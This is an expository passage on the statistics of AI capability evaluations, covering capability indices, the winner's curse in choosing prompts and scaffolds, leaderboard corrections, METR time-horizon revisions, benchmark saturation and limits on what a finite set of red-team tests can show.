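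For a dangerous capability, the greater risk is that a composite underrates a specialised system. The hypothetical ninth system in the earlier example was strong at hacking but only average at maths and translation. If success depends on hacking skill, it should complete the attack, yet its three standardised scores average only 0.41. Among the other systems, the highest composite score for a failure was 0.10 and the lowest for a success was 0.94, so a cut-off at the midpoint, 0.52, would predict that the ninth system fails. Epoch AI likewise warns that a highly specialised system may have a low index value despite being very capable in its own field.

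Indices for particular fields are a compromise. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The first two keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimate a system's capability from the benchmarks in that field alone. A system with a maths value of 160 and a general value of 155 is better at maths than expected from its overall results. The general index includes almost no security tests, so the cybersecurity version adds 34 more benchmarks. Trying all four indices on the eight systems would raise the chance of an accidental perfect split from 1.8% to at most about 7%, a modest increase in return for being able to detect a specialist. An analyst who has good reason to expect that hacking skill drives the outcome can avoid this increase by specifying the cybersecurity index in advance.

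These scales also change over time. Epoch AI refits the general index to all its data as new results arrive, so a system's value can shift slightly even when none of its own scores has changed. It also scales the field-specific indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, which makes them unsuitable for tracking long-term progress within a field. If security skills improved faster than everything else for two years, a fixed mark on the cybersecurity index would represent a higher level of skill than the company intended. A company that sets a threshold on an index therefore needs to specify the index version in its policy and re-estimate the threshold whenever it adopts a new version.

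## When the best prompt, scaffold or system is picked on the test itself

An AI system's score depends on its set-up, meaning the prompt, scaffold and tools it works with, and evaluators usually try several set-ups. If they pick the one that scores highest on the test tasks and report that same score, it will be too high on average, and so will any threshold estimated from those results. This is called the winner's curse. The highest of several noisy scores tends to belong to a set-up that was lucky as well as good, and the luck won't carry over to new tasks.

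### The size of the winner's curse

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 set-ups on 50 tasks, and every set-up has a true success rate of 40%. The standard error of one score is √(0.4 × 0.6/50), or 6.9 percentage points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring set-up should score about 53%, which is 13 points above its true rate.

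The scores won't really be independent, because all 20 set-ups attempt the same tasks. If the 50 tasks happen to be easy, every score rises. Luck that all the set-ups share can't decide which of them wins, and it is as likely to lower the winning score as to raise it. Only the luck peculiar to each set-up inflates the winner. If the errors have a correlation of ρ,

expected inflation = κ × √(p(1 − p)/N) × √(1 − ρ)

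where p is the true success rate, N is the number of tasks, and κ is the expected largest value among as many standard normal draws as there are set-ups. With a correlation of 0.6, the 13 points become about 8.

| Set-ups tried | 50 tasks, independent errors | 50 tasks, correlation 0.6 | 500 tasks, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 points | 5 points | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 13 points | 8 points | 2.6 points |
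| 100 | 17 points | 11 points | 3.5 points |

Going from 20 set-ups to 100 adds only about a third to the inflation, while having a tenth as many tasks roughly triples it.

Errors of this size can easily carry a system past a threshold. Suppose a company will add safeguards once a system passes half of the 50 tasks. A single set-up with a true success rate of 40% has a 10% chance of passing 25 or more. The chance that at least one of 20 such set-ups does so is 87% if their errors are independent, and about 45% if their errors are correlated at 0.6. These errors also inflate time horizons. If the tasks are all of similar length and the success curve has a slope of 0.84, the shared slope fitted to METR's data, scoring 53% instead of 40% makes the estimated 50% time horizon 1.9 times too long, and scoring 48% makes it 1.5 times too long.

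Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated the problem with 500 questions and set-ups that all had a true success rate of about 60%. On average, the best set-up scored 1.5 points too high when picked from three, 3.7 points too high when picked from 20, and 4.0 points too high when picked from 50. For 20 set-ups the formula gives 3.6, using the correlation of about 0.23 that their simulated questions imply. They also compared two equally good AI systems, and the one with 50 set-ups to choose from beat the one with three 94% of the time. A developer that tries more prompts on its newest system than on its older ones could therefore report progress where there is none.

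### Correcting a leaderboard

The winner's curse also affects public leaderboards, where many teams enter their own combinations of language model and scaffold. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, propose a correction called RULER, short for Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report. It starts from the table of every entrant's result on every task:

1. Draw m tasks at random, with replacement, from the N tasks in the test. Keep all the entrants' results on each drawn task together. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, which is 268 for a test of 500 tasks.
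2. Find the entrant with the highest score on the drawn tasks.
3. Subtract that entrant's score on all N tasks from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because scores on fewer tasks are noisier, and subtract the result from the leader's published score.

This is called an m-out-of-N bootstrap. Harrell's bootstrap, described earlier, draws as many observations as the sample contains, which works poorly when several entrants are nearly tied. Part of each observed gap between them is luck, but this method treats the whole gap as real, so the top entrant changes too rarely from one resample to the next and the correction is too small. Smaller draws add enough noise to outweigh those gaps. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The ordinary bootstrap reduced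 that error to 0.46 points, and RULER reduced it to 0.21.

On the real SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entrants and 500 tasks at the time, two entrants tied for first at 79.2%. RULER lowers both by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The order is also uncertain. Each of the two leaders came first in about 30% of the same resamples, and the third-place entrant came first in 26%.

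The true scores of real entrants are unknown, so Xu and colleagues tested RULER by splitting the tasks of 14 benchmarks into random halves. They picked the winner on one half and checked its score on the other. RULER reduced the error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73, averaged over the benchmarks. A single corrected score can still be far from the true score. In the simulation, RULER reduced the typical error for one winner only from 1.97 points to 1.55.

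RULER allows for any correlation between entrants on the same task, but it assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population and that the list of entrants is fixed. Its proof also assumes that the entrants fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between them, and it holds only as the number of tasks grows very large. When one entrant is far ahead, RULER still subtracts something even though there is almost no winner's curse to remove. In an example with two entrants 10 points apart on 500 tasks, RULER subtracted 0.18 points on average, while the true inflation was less than 0.01 points.

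The method is less reliable with few tasks. Two of the 14 benchmarks have only 50 tasks, so each half had 25.

| Benchmark | Winner's score too high by | RULER's correction | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 4.4 points | 5.9 points | 1.6 points too low |
| LiveBench (following instructions) | 7.8 points | 4.6 points | 3.2 points too high |

The result also depends on m, the number of tasks in each draw, and Xu and colleagues know of no generally valid way to choose it. For the full set of 50 airline tasks, the correction is 3.1 points when m is 33 and 6.1 points when m is 4.

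An evaluator who has tried 20 set-ups on one AI system can apply RULER to them if the results of all 20 are still available. Leaderboards show only submitted results, so if a team tries 20 prompts on the public tasks and submits only the best, RULER can't account for the other 19.

### Repeated splits over a frozen shortlist

Zhang and colleagues' own method, SIREN, doesn't adjust the winner's score. It estimates how well a procedure for choosing among set-ups would do on new tasks:

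1. Search for good set-ups on development tasks, then freeze a shortlist.
2. Take a separate pool of evaluation tasks and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score each shortlisted set-up on the first half, and give higher-scoring set-ups more weight.
4. Use those weights to average the set-ups' scores on the second half.
5. Repeat with new random splits, ten in their experiments, and average the results.

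The weight of a set-up with score s is proportional to exp(s/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest-scoring set-up. A set-up that scores 50% gets 2.7 times the weight of one that scores 40% when τ is 0.1, but only 1.1 times the weight when τ is 1, the value used in the main experiments. SIREN's result in those experiments is therefore close to a plain average over the shortlist, which is too low for anyone who intends to use the best set-up on the shortlist.

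The temperature largely explains why SIREN seems to do so well in the paper's main comparison. On maths and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the winner's score overshot SIREN's target by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average. But that target was the performance of a nearly random choice from the shortlist, while the winner's score was estimating the performance of the best set-up. When the researchers compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average errors were 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. The winner's curse was small because there were more than 1,000 evaluation questions and at most ten set-ups on a shortlist.

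Putting all the weight on the leader would bring SIREN closer to what most evaluators want, but it makes the intervals less reliable. When two set-ups are nearly equal, the lead can switch from one split to the next, and the interval formula leaves out that variation. In simulations with 500 questions, coverage of the 95% intervals fell as low as 89.8%. With smooth weights at a temperature of 0.1, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

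SIREN assumes that the evaluation tasks are independent and were not used in the search, and its theory requires many tasks. In simulations with 100 questions, the intervals still had about the right coverage but were 13 to 19 points wide. If the width continues to scale inversely with the square root of the number of questions, 50 questions would give intervals of roughly 18 to 26 points.

### Loops that keep whatever scores better

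Some AI systems now run this kind of search on themselves in a self-improvement loop. The system proposes changes to its own instructions, tests them on a small selection set, and keeps a change if the score goes up. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran such loops with small Qwen models on three tasks: classifying questions by topic, sorting bank customers' queries, and solving school mathematics problems. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on the selection set, which stayed the same throughout. The researchers then measured accuracy on 600 other questions.

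One set of pre-registered experiments used selection sets of 16, 64 or 256 questions. The final score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the other questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. In the loops that sorted bank queries with a 16-question set, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while the true accuracy didn't improve.

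After the first round, most proposed changes were harmful. In an earlier set of runs, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were better than the version they would have replaced, so there were few real improvements to find, and selection could easily favor a rewrite that scored well by luck. Hu and Tang also checked how much of the best rewrite's lead over the average rewrite would remain on other questions, using selection sets of 8 to 256 questions. With 16 questions, 1% to 51% of the lead remained.

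The inflation grows at different rates in different rounds. Once a loop keeps a version with a lucky score, later versions have to beat that score, so further changes are harder to accept. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It may limit how much luck inflates the score, but may also cause the loop to reject real improvements.

Stricter rules for accepting changes didn't help. Requiring a statistically significant improvement lost 7 and 12 points of real gain for the two models that classified questions. Choosing a version on half of the selection set and confirming it on the other half was no better overall than the simple rule.

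Hu and Tang found the same problem outside these loops, in GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts. When they started it from a prompt it had already improved and gave it 16 validation questions, it reported further gains of 25 points on two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Hu and Tang removed the bias in the reported gain by scoring the first and latest versions of the instructions on a small audit set, 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This also cut the gain's typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains people hope to measure. The audit took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as a loop with 16 questions uses to test its candidates.

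A more careful search may be able to allow for some of the luck in its validation scores. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that reran the validation of its best prompt, got a score 4.2 points lower, and decided to trust only improvements of 3 to 5 points that appeared consistently. On another task, the agent used what it had learned about overfitting to write a new prompt, which it submitted without validating. That prompt scored 52.0% on 150 test examples, compared with 49.3% for the best-validated prompt. The difference is only four examples, so it could easily be chance.

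### Using the same public test for years

The formula for the winner's curse assumes that the evaluator fixed all the set-ups before seeing any scores. If each attempt builds on earlier scores, the inflation can be larger. Suppose someone fills in 20 answer sheets at random for a test of 50 yes-or-no questions. The best sheet should get about 63% right. If they see all 20 scores, they can reverse the answers on every sheet that scored below half, then take the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet should get about 69% right, although its author is only guessing and would average 50% on new questions.

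Adaptive data analysis is the study of this problem. One approach is to limit how much each score reveals about the test. The Ladder, a leaderboard method designed by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt in 2015, shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. This keeps the team from using small gains due to luck to guide its next submission.

Reusing a large test may do little harm in practice. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues reviewed more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, in which teams had submitted many times to the same public leaderboard. They compared the public scores with final scores on separate data and found little sign of serious overfitting. But competition test sets are usually far larger than a hand-built set of 50 or 200 tasks, where each result reveals more about the individual answers. It is also hard to correct for years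 of reuse, because nobody counts how many versions each team has tried. (Training an AI system on the test tasks themselves is a separate problem, covered in the next section.)

### The danger of searching too little

When evaluators test for dangerous capabilities, trying too few set-ups could be a worse mistake than trying many and picking the best on the test itself. People who want to misuse an AI system will look for a set-up that works, so an evaluator who tries only one prompt may conclude that the system lacks an ability that others will soon find.

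Hu and Tang's results show how much a set-up can matter. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from a one-sentence instruction for classifying questions, its loops gained 37 to 39 points of real accuracy, nearly all in the first round. An evaluator who tested only the original instruction would have missed this gain.

The best set-up is also hard to guess. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) tested all 81 combinations of two AI systems working in different roles. The best pair was often not the one that the systems' individual abilities suggested. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest system alone, but did consistently badly as the planner.

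A company may want a safety margin in its capability estimate because a false alarm is less harmful than a missed danger. It would do better to choose that margin openly and add it to an unbiased estimate than to report the winning score and treat the inflation as the margin. The size of the inflation is unrelated to the size of the danger. For 20 equally good set-ups with independent errors, it is 13 points on a test of 50 tasks and 4 points on a test of 500. It also doesn't account for better set-ups that the evaluator never thought of.

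### Separate tasks for searching and testing

Evaluators can search as hard as they like without inflating the result if they search on one set of tasks, the development tasks, and run the final test on another. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend this for researchers who use AI systems to label texts. They divide the search for a prompt into explore, select and evaluate steps, and they tell researchers to keep the examples used to judge the AI's labels out of its prompts and training data. They also suggest deciding in advance how good the results need to be, so that researchers know when to stop. For a dangerous capability, it makes more sense to stop when further searching on the development tasks no longer improves the results.

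To see what separate tasks cost, suppose that the 20 set-ups aren't equally good. Their true success rates average 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. In Hu and Tang's statistical model, the share of the winner's lead over the average set-up that is real is

s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true success rates and e is the standard error peculiar to each set-up. With 50 tasks, e is 4.4 points, so about 57% of the lead is real. The table compares four ways of running the evaluation.

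| Plan | True success rate of the chosen set-up | Average reported score | Typical chance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set-up, no search, 50 test tasks | 40% | 40% | 7 points |
| Search and report on the same 50 tasks | 47% | 52% | 6 points |
| Search on 25 tasks, test on the other 25 | 46% | 46% | 10 points |
| Search on 50 tasks, test on 50 new ones | 47% | 47% | 7 points |

Skipping the search understates what the system can do by 7 points, and reporting the score from the search overstates it by 5. Splitting the 50 tasks between the search and the test removes the overstatement and still finds a set-up almost as good, but the smaller test makes the score noisier. Writing 50 more tasks would solve that problem too, but it would take much more work.

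As in cross-validation, each task family needs to stay entirely on one side of the split. When a program does all the searching, the evaluator can repeat the search in nested cross-validation instead of using a single split, so that every task is used for testing. People can't repeat their own search this way because they remember the tasks.

Long tasks are the hardest to spare for development: using half of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more would leave about 15 to determine the thresholds of the strongest systems. An evaluator could instead choose the set-up using shorter tasks and keep all the long ones for the test, but the best set-up for short tasks may not suit long ones. For example, a scaffold that helps a system keep notes might make no difference in a ten-minute task but matter a great deal in a 20-hour one. Including a few long tasks in development would reveal the most obvious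 failures of this kind.

Test tasks give a fair score only if their results don't influence the set-up. If an evaluator changes the prompt because of a disappointing score and tries again, those tasks have become development tasks, and the evaluator needs new tasks to get an unbiased score for the new prompt.

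## What internal validation cannot show about a hand-built test set

Cross-validation and the bootstrap reuse existing tasks, so they show how an AI system would do on new tasks only if the existing ones are a random draw from the tasks of interest. Pollsters come close to a random draw by picking names from a register. There is no register of software work, so evaluators write tasks or collect them from others, and the set depends on what they thought of, could build and could score.

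Suppose the tasks fall into several kinds. Each kind makes up a share p of the real work and a share q of the test set, and an AI system has a success rate of s on it. On top of the usual sampling noise, the system's score then has an error of

Σ (q − p) × s

Adding more tasks in the same proportions reduces the noise but doesn't change this error, and resampling measures only the noise.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents used inside the company succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks that involved launching them, and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the software that runs finished models. An evaluator who found the last kind hard to score might leave it out and write 100 tasks, half on monitoring and half on launching. The expected score is 57%, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 67%. But if half the real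 work is writing that code and the rest is split evenly between monitoring and launching, the true success rate is 41%. Using a thousand monitoring and launching tasks would narrow the interval to between 54% and 60%, which would make the evaluator more confident in an estimate that is still about 16 percentage points too high.

### How authors choose tasks

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic, quoting differences from ordinary work that METR's own researchers listed. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. No task involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

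The need for automatic scoring also favours work that AI systems have practised. Developers use reinforcement learning to train their systems on tasks that a program can score, so a test author who picks such tasks is choosing the kind of work that developers train for. A main author on METR's original paper raised this problem in a METR note, writing that METR would have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do to avoid overstating real-world performance altogether.

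Thresholds can be very different for other kinds of work. According to the same note, METR applied its method to other fields and found similar time horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't correlate with an AI system's success rate, although the price should roughly reflect the hours involved. If success were also unrelated to the hours, the success curve for those jobs would be flat and have no threshold.

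Authors choose tasks by difficulty too. METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly writes tasks that current systems can't do but might manage within a year or two. An author may also drop tasks that are too easy for current systems. Suppose an AI system passes 24 of 40 one-hour tasks, and the author drops 12 of those 24. The system's score falls from 60% to 43%. With a slope of 0.84, its 50% threshold falls from 97 minutes to 43 minutes, although the system hasn't changed.

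Dropping tasks that an older system passed can also create false progress. Suppose the older system and a newer one would each pass 60% of the original 40 tasks, but their successes are unrelated. After dropping 12 tasks that the older system passed, its score on the remaining 28 is 43%. The newer system should still pass about 60% of them, so it appears to be 17 points better. In practice, AI systems tend to pass the same tasks, which makes the false gain smaller.

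### When a few tasks decide the result

METR's original set had 170 tasks, but only 14 took people between one and four hours. The leading systems' time horizons passed through this range during 2025, rising from just under one hour to nearly five. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task between two and four hours, but there were only about six of these and most were cybersecurity puzzles, so the failures could reflect either a limit on the length of task it could handle or a weakness in security work.

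The bootstrap partly allows for this, because some resamples leave out the security tasks, but it can't show how the system would have done on kinds of three-hour task that METR never wrote.

As described earlier, excluding the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour threshold by 40%. The full descriptions and solutions of these tasks are online, with a request not to train on them. If Anthropic had trained on them anyway, a problem known as contamination, the 12-hour figure would partly reflect memorized solutions.

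METR found little sign of this. Anthropic denied it, and METR's simple checks suggested that the system hadn't memorised the RE-Bench research problems. The gains also fit the system's strength at optimisation, which Anthropic's own tests had shown too. Claude Opus 4.5 had failed at least some attempts on six public tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved on five of them, including the four RE-Bench problems. The fifth task is to find a formula that fits some data, which is also a kind of optimisation, and success there rose from 0% to 83%. Opus 4.6 still failed every attempt at the sixth task, although a memorised solution would have helped there too.

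Excluding the public tasks can't show whether contamination raised a model's scores, because it also removes a whole kind of work. All five RE-Bench problems are public, so METR has no private ones to compare them with. A better test would be to write a few new problems of the same type. If Claude Opus 4.6 did equally well on those, contamination would be an unlikely explanation for its scores on the public ones. Of the 157 HCAST tasks, 28 are public, so an analyst could compare them with private tasks of similar length and subject.

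Most other AI systems' 50% thresholds changed little without the public tasks, and some rose, which is evidence against widespread contamination. The 80% thresholds changed more, and most of the recent systems did somewhat worse. Training on similar tasks is harder to rule out than training on the tasks themselves. The subjects of the HCAST tasks are public, and developers have commercial reasons to train on security and machine learning anyway. A system trained this way is better at such work, but its time horizon may overstate how well it does other work of the same length.

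### From 170 tasks to 228

External validation needs new tasks. About a third of the tasks in METR's January 2026 set were new. The table gives the 50% thresholds, in minutes, for the systems that METR lists with estimates from both sets.

| AI system | Old estimate (95% interval) | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 | −57% |
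| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 | +11% |

Six of the seven new estimates lie inside the old intervals, and the other is just below the lower limit of its old interval. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks. Only part of the set was new, so the estimates should have changed less.

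The estimates for both versions of GPT-4 fell, while those for all the newer systems rose. Chance could produce this pattern, but so could new short tasks that were harder than the old ones, or new long tasks that were easier. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of updating the set without rigid selection criteria.

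METR had changed its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five systems on the old tasks with both programs. With Inspect, o3's estimate fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, so the software had no consistent effect. On the new tasks, three systems had nearly the same thresholds with either program. METR also tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, so the change of software can't explain that system's 35% fall.

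The revision did make the estimates for strong systems more precise. With more long tasks, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times.

### Whether trends are steadier than single thresholds

METR usually replies to doubts about individual thresholds by saying that the trend across systems matters more. The METR note cannot say whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5, but it stands by the long-run estimate of one doubling every six to seven months.

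The trend is steady because the horizons cover such a wide range. The author gives the example of GPT-2, whose horizon could be half a second or three seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six years later, had a horizon of 56 minutes. A line through just those two systems gives a doubling time of 172 days with the shorter GPT-2 horizon and 216 days with the longer one. A sixfold error in GPT-2's horizon therefore changes the doubling time by only about a quarter, and fitting the line to many systems reduces the effect further.

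METR's change of tasks provides a test of this reply.

| Systems included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the first row agree closely partly because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old estimates in both calculations. In the other two rows the doubling time fell by about a fifth. That is less than the largest change in a threshold, 57%, but its effect compounds. Over two years, a doubling time of 165 days means 21-fold growth, while one of 131 days means 48-fold growth. The two sets of systems also differ somewhat, which may account for part of the change.

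The steady doubling times that ErnestScribbler found, described earlier, came from varying the human times while keeping METR's tasks. The January revision changed the tasks. It lowered the early thresholds and raised the later ones, and both changes made the trend steeper.

The reply holds best for trends over many years. For recent months there are fewer systems, and their horizons cover a narrower range. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration since late 2025 was real or a statistical artefact. A steady trend also does little to help a company that has to decide whether a particular system has crossed a threshold.

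### The November 2026 update

METR changed its tasks again on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations of public AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier set.

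The rapid growth continued on the longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent systems can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the January set's figures of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

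The earlier trends can also be used as forecasts. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes on the January set. A doubling time of 131 days would give a horizon of 25 hours a year later, when OpenAI was already assessing Astra, and a doubling time of 89 days would give 62 hours. A working week of about 40 hours falls between the two, so the forecasts were roughly right, but they were too far apart to help much in setting a date.

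For one open-ended task, METR asked AI systems to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at another open-ended task, scoring philosophical arguments. Resampling the older tasks could not have revealed these weaknesses, because those tasks all had answers that a program could check. To judge how poor the evaluation designs were, we would need to know how often designs by people would meet the same standard.

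OpenAI's records of its own research work give another comparison. The table shows OpenAI's estimated success rates at two task lengths. The thresholds come from drawing a logistic curve through each pair of rates, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| Month in 2026 | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | 50% threshold | 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
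| October | 46% | 35% | 2 h 13 min | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 2 hours 13 minutes is about one-eighteenth of a 40-hour week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds an even larger gap at 80% success. Naam puts the threshold for real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and calculates that METR-style estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Those estimates were projected from a general capability index rather than measured by METR.

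Much of the gap may arise because the two organisations base their times on people who know the code to different degrees. METR's times are for capable newcomers. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know the code well, a task it rates at two hours could be a 20-hour task on METR's scale. Naam argues that a tenfold adjustment for expertise still leaves a large discrepancy. The ambiguity of many real tasks may also contribute, though Naam's figure for OpenAI already includes a correction for ambiguous and impossible requests.

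Naam also argues that progress on real work is much slower than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. Whether this holds depends on the success rate used. In the table, the 50% threshold rose 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling every five months, while the 80% threshold rose by less than a third. The 80% thresholds are rough extrapolations because each curve has only two points. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

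### When the tasks become too easy

A test is saturated when the best AI systems pass nearly everything in it. Saturation is especially damaging to a threshold estimate, because without failures we can't tell where the success curve falls. METR had doubled its number of long tasks in January, but its *February 2026 progress report* already described the expanded set as nearly saturated. The full title of METR's November update ends with "and are getting harder to measure".

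*Think Fast*, a collection of 37 benchmarks, tests what AI systems can do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 saturated four of the benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten. *Estimating GPT 6 Astra's no CoT time horizon* warns that scores this high make an S-shaped curve less appropriate.

Writing harder tasks is slow, so researchers have looked for more information in the tasks that systems already pass. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs and several other institutions, used the transcripts, which record how each system reached its answer. The method worked as follows:

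1. For each half-year, the researchers called a question easy if the three strongest systems from the previous half-year all answered it correctly.
2. They collected the new systems' correct answers to easy questions, including the reasoning and any use of tools.
3. Another AI system acted as a judge and compared these transcripts in pairs with those of older systems.
4. From the comparisons, the researchers predicted each new system's ability on the harder questions, then checked the prediction against its actual results.

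Across 16 systems, the mean squared error was 0.26, 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that used only scores. Simpler methods, such as measuring the length of the answers or having the judge score each transcript separately, weren't significantly better than the baseline. But the baseline was easy to beat, because it assumed that every new system was as able as the average system from the previous half-year. New systems are usually better than old ones, so a forecast that continued the trend would have been a harder test.

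The method also needs a system's full reasoning, which evaluators often lack because companies don't always release it. Hiding the reasoning made the error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science.

The predictions were less reliable in earlier periods. The researchers tested five half-years in mathematics and five in science, and pairwise judging was no better than the baseline in four of these ten tests. Judges that compared against systems from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. The transcripts of older systems were therefore a poor guide to a new type of AI system, which is the case where an evaluator most needs a warning.

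### What a finite test can certify

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines when results on a limited number of tasks can guarantee something about a whole family of tasks. The answer depends on whether the claim is about an average or about every case.

For averages, one test set can sometimes cover several settings, such as different companies that will use the same AI system. If the settings have no tasks in common, ten settings can need about ten times as many tasks as one. If they contain the same kinds of task in different proportions, the analyst can reuse the results by multiplying each one by p/q, the share of that kind in the real work divided by its share in the test. The cost of a mismatch depends on the chi-squared divergence,

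χ² = Σ p²/q − 1

For m settings, Wu and colleagues prove that a sufficient number of tasks is of the order of

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

where ε is the largest acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and V is the χ² of the worst-covered setting when the evaluator has chosen the best possible mix of tasks.

Suppose 80% of a test set is monitoring work and 20% is coding, but the real proportions are reversed. Then χ² is 2.25, and 100 tasks give the analyst about as much information as 31 tasks in the right proportions. If a kind of task is missing from the test set, q is zero and χ² is infinite. The 100 tasks at the start of this section had this problem, which weighting can't fix.

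It is much harder to guarantee how an AI system behaves in every case, for example that it never helps with a certain attack or always adds two numbers correctly. Suppose there are about a million possible questions and the system gets 100 of them wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, a test of 1,000 questions has only a 9% chance of including any of them. Wu and colleagues prove that, for systems as simple as small logic circuits, reliably distinguishing perfect performance from a few hidden errors requires nearly as many test questions as the number of possible questions divided by the number of errors, however the test questions are chosen. In this example, that is about 10,000.

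This result describes the worst case for an evaluator who sees only a system's answers. Real failures may cluster in ways that make them easier to find, and an evaluator who can show this may be able to justify a stronger claim.

Even the more encouraging result for averages assumes that the evaluator has a complete description of the tasks of interest. METR doesn't have one for its time horizons. Its note on limitations says that the distribution behind the task set isn't well defined, and that different reasonable ways of extending it to longer tasks could give quite different trends. To apply the weights, METR would first have to decide which kinds of task a time horizon should cover and how common each kind is.

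## Planning the sample and reporting the result

The sample size an evaluation needs depends on the claim it has to support. With a few dozen tasks, an evaluator can show that an AI system rarely succeeds at a kind of task, but developing a rule that predicts which new systems will show a dangerous outcome can take hundreds of systems.

### When an AI system never succeeds

Suppose an AI system fails all n tasks in a test. If its true success rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

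p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 tasks, the limit is 14%. The Wilson interval given earlier for the same result ends at 16% because it is two-sided and allows only a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. For larger samples, the limit is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

| Independent tasks, all failed | Upper 95% limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
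| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

The last two rows come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which applies the formula to public sets of harmful requests. AdvBench has 520 requests, and the largest set the paper reviews has 2,100. StrongREJECT has 313, so a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests has a 73% chance of completing the set without giving one.

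A low limit on the success rate per attempt may still be too high if people can try many times. With a success rate of 0.14% and independent attempts, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives limits on the chance that an AI agent completes a multi-step task within a set number of attempts, and warns that these limits depend on modelling assumptions that the tests don't check.

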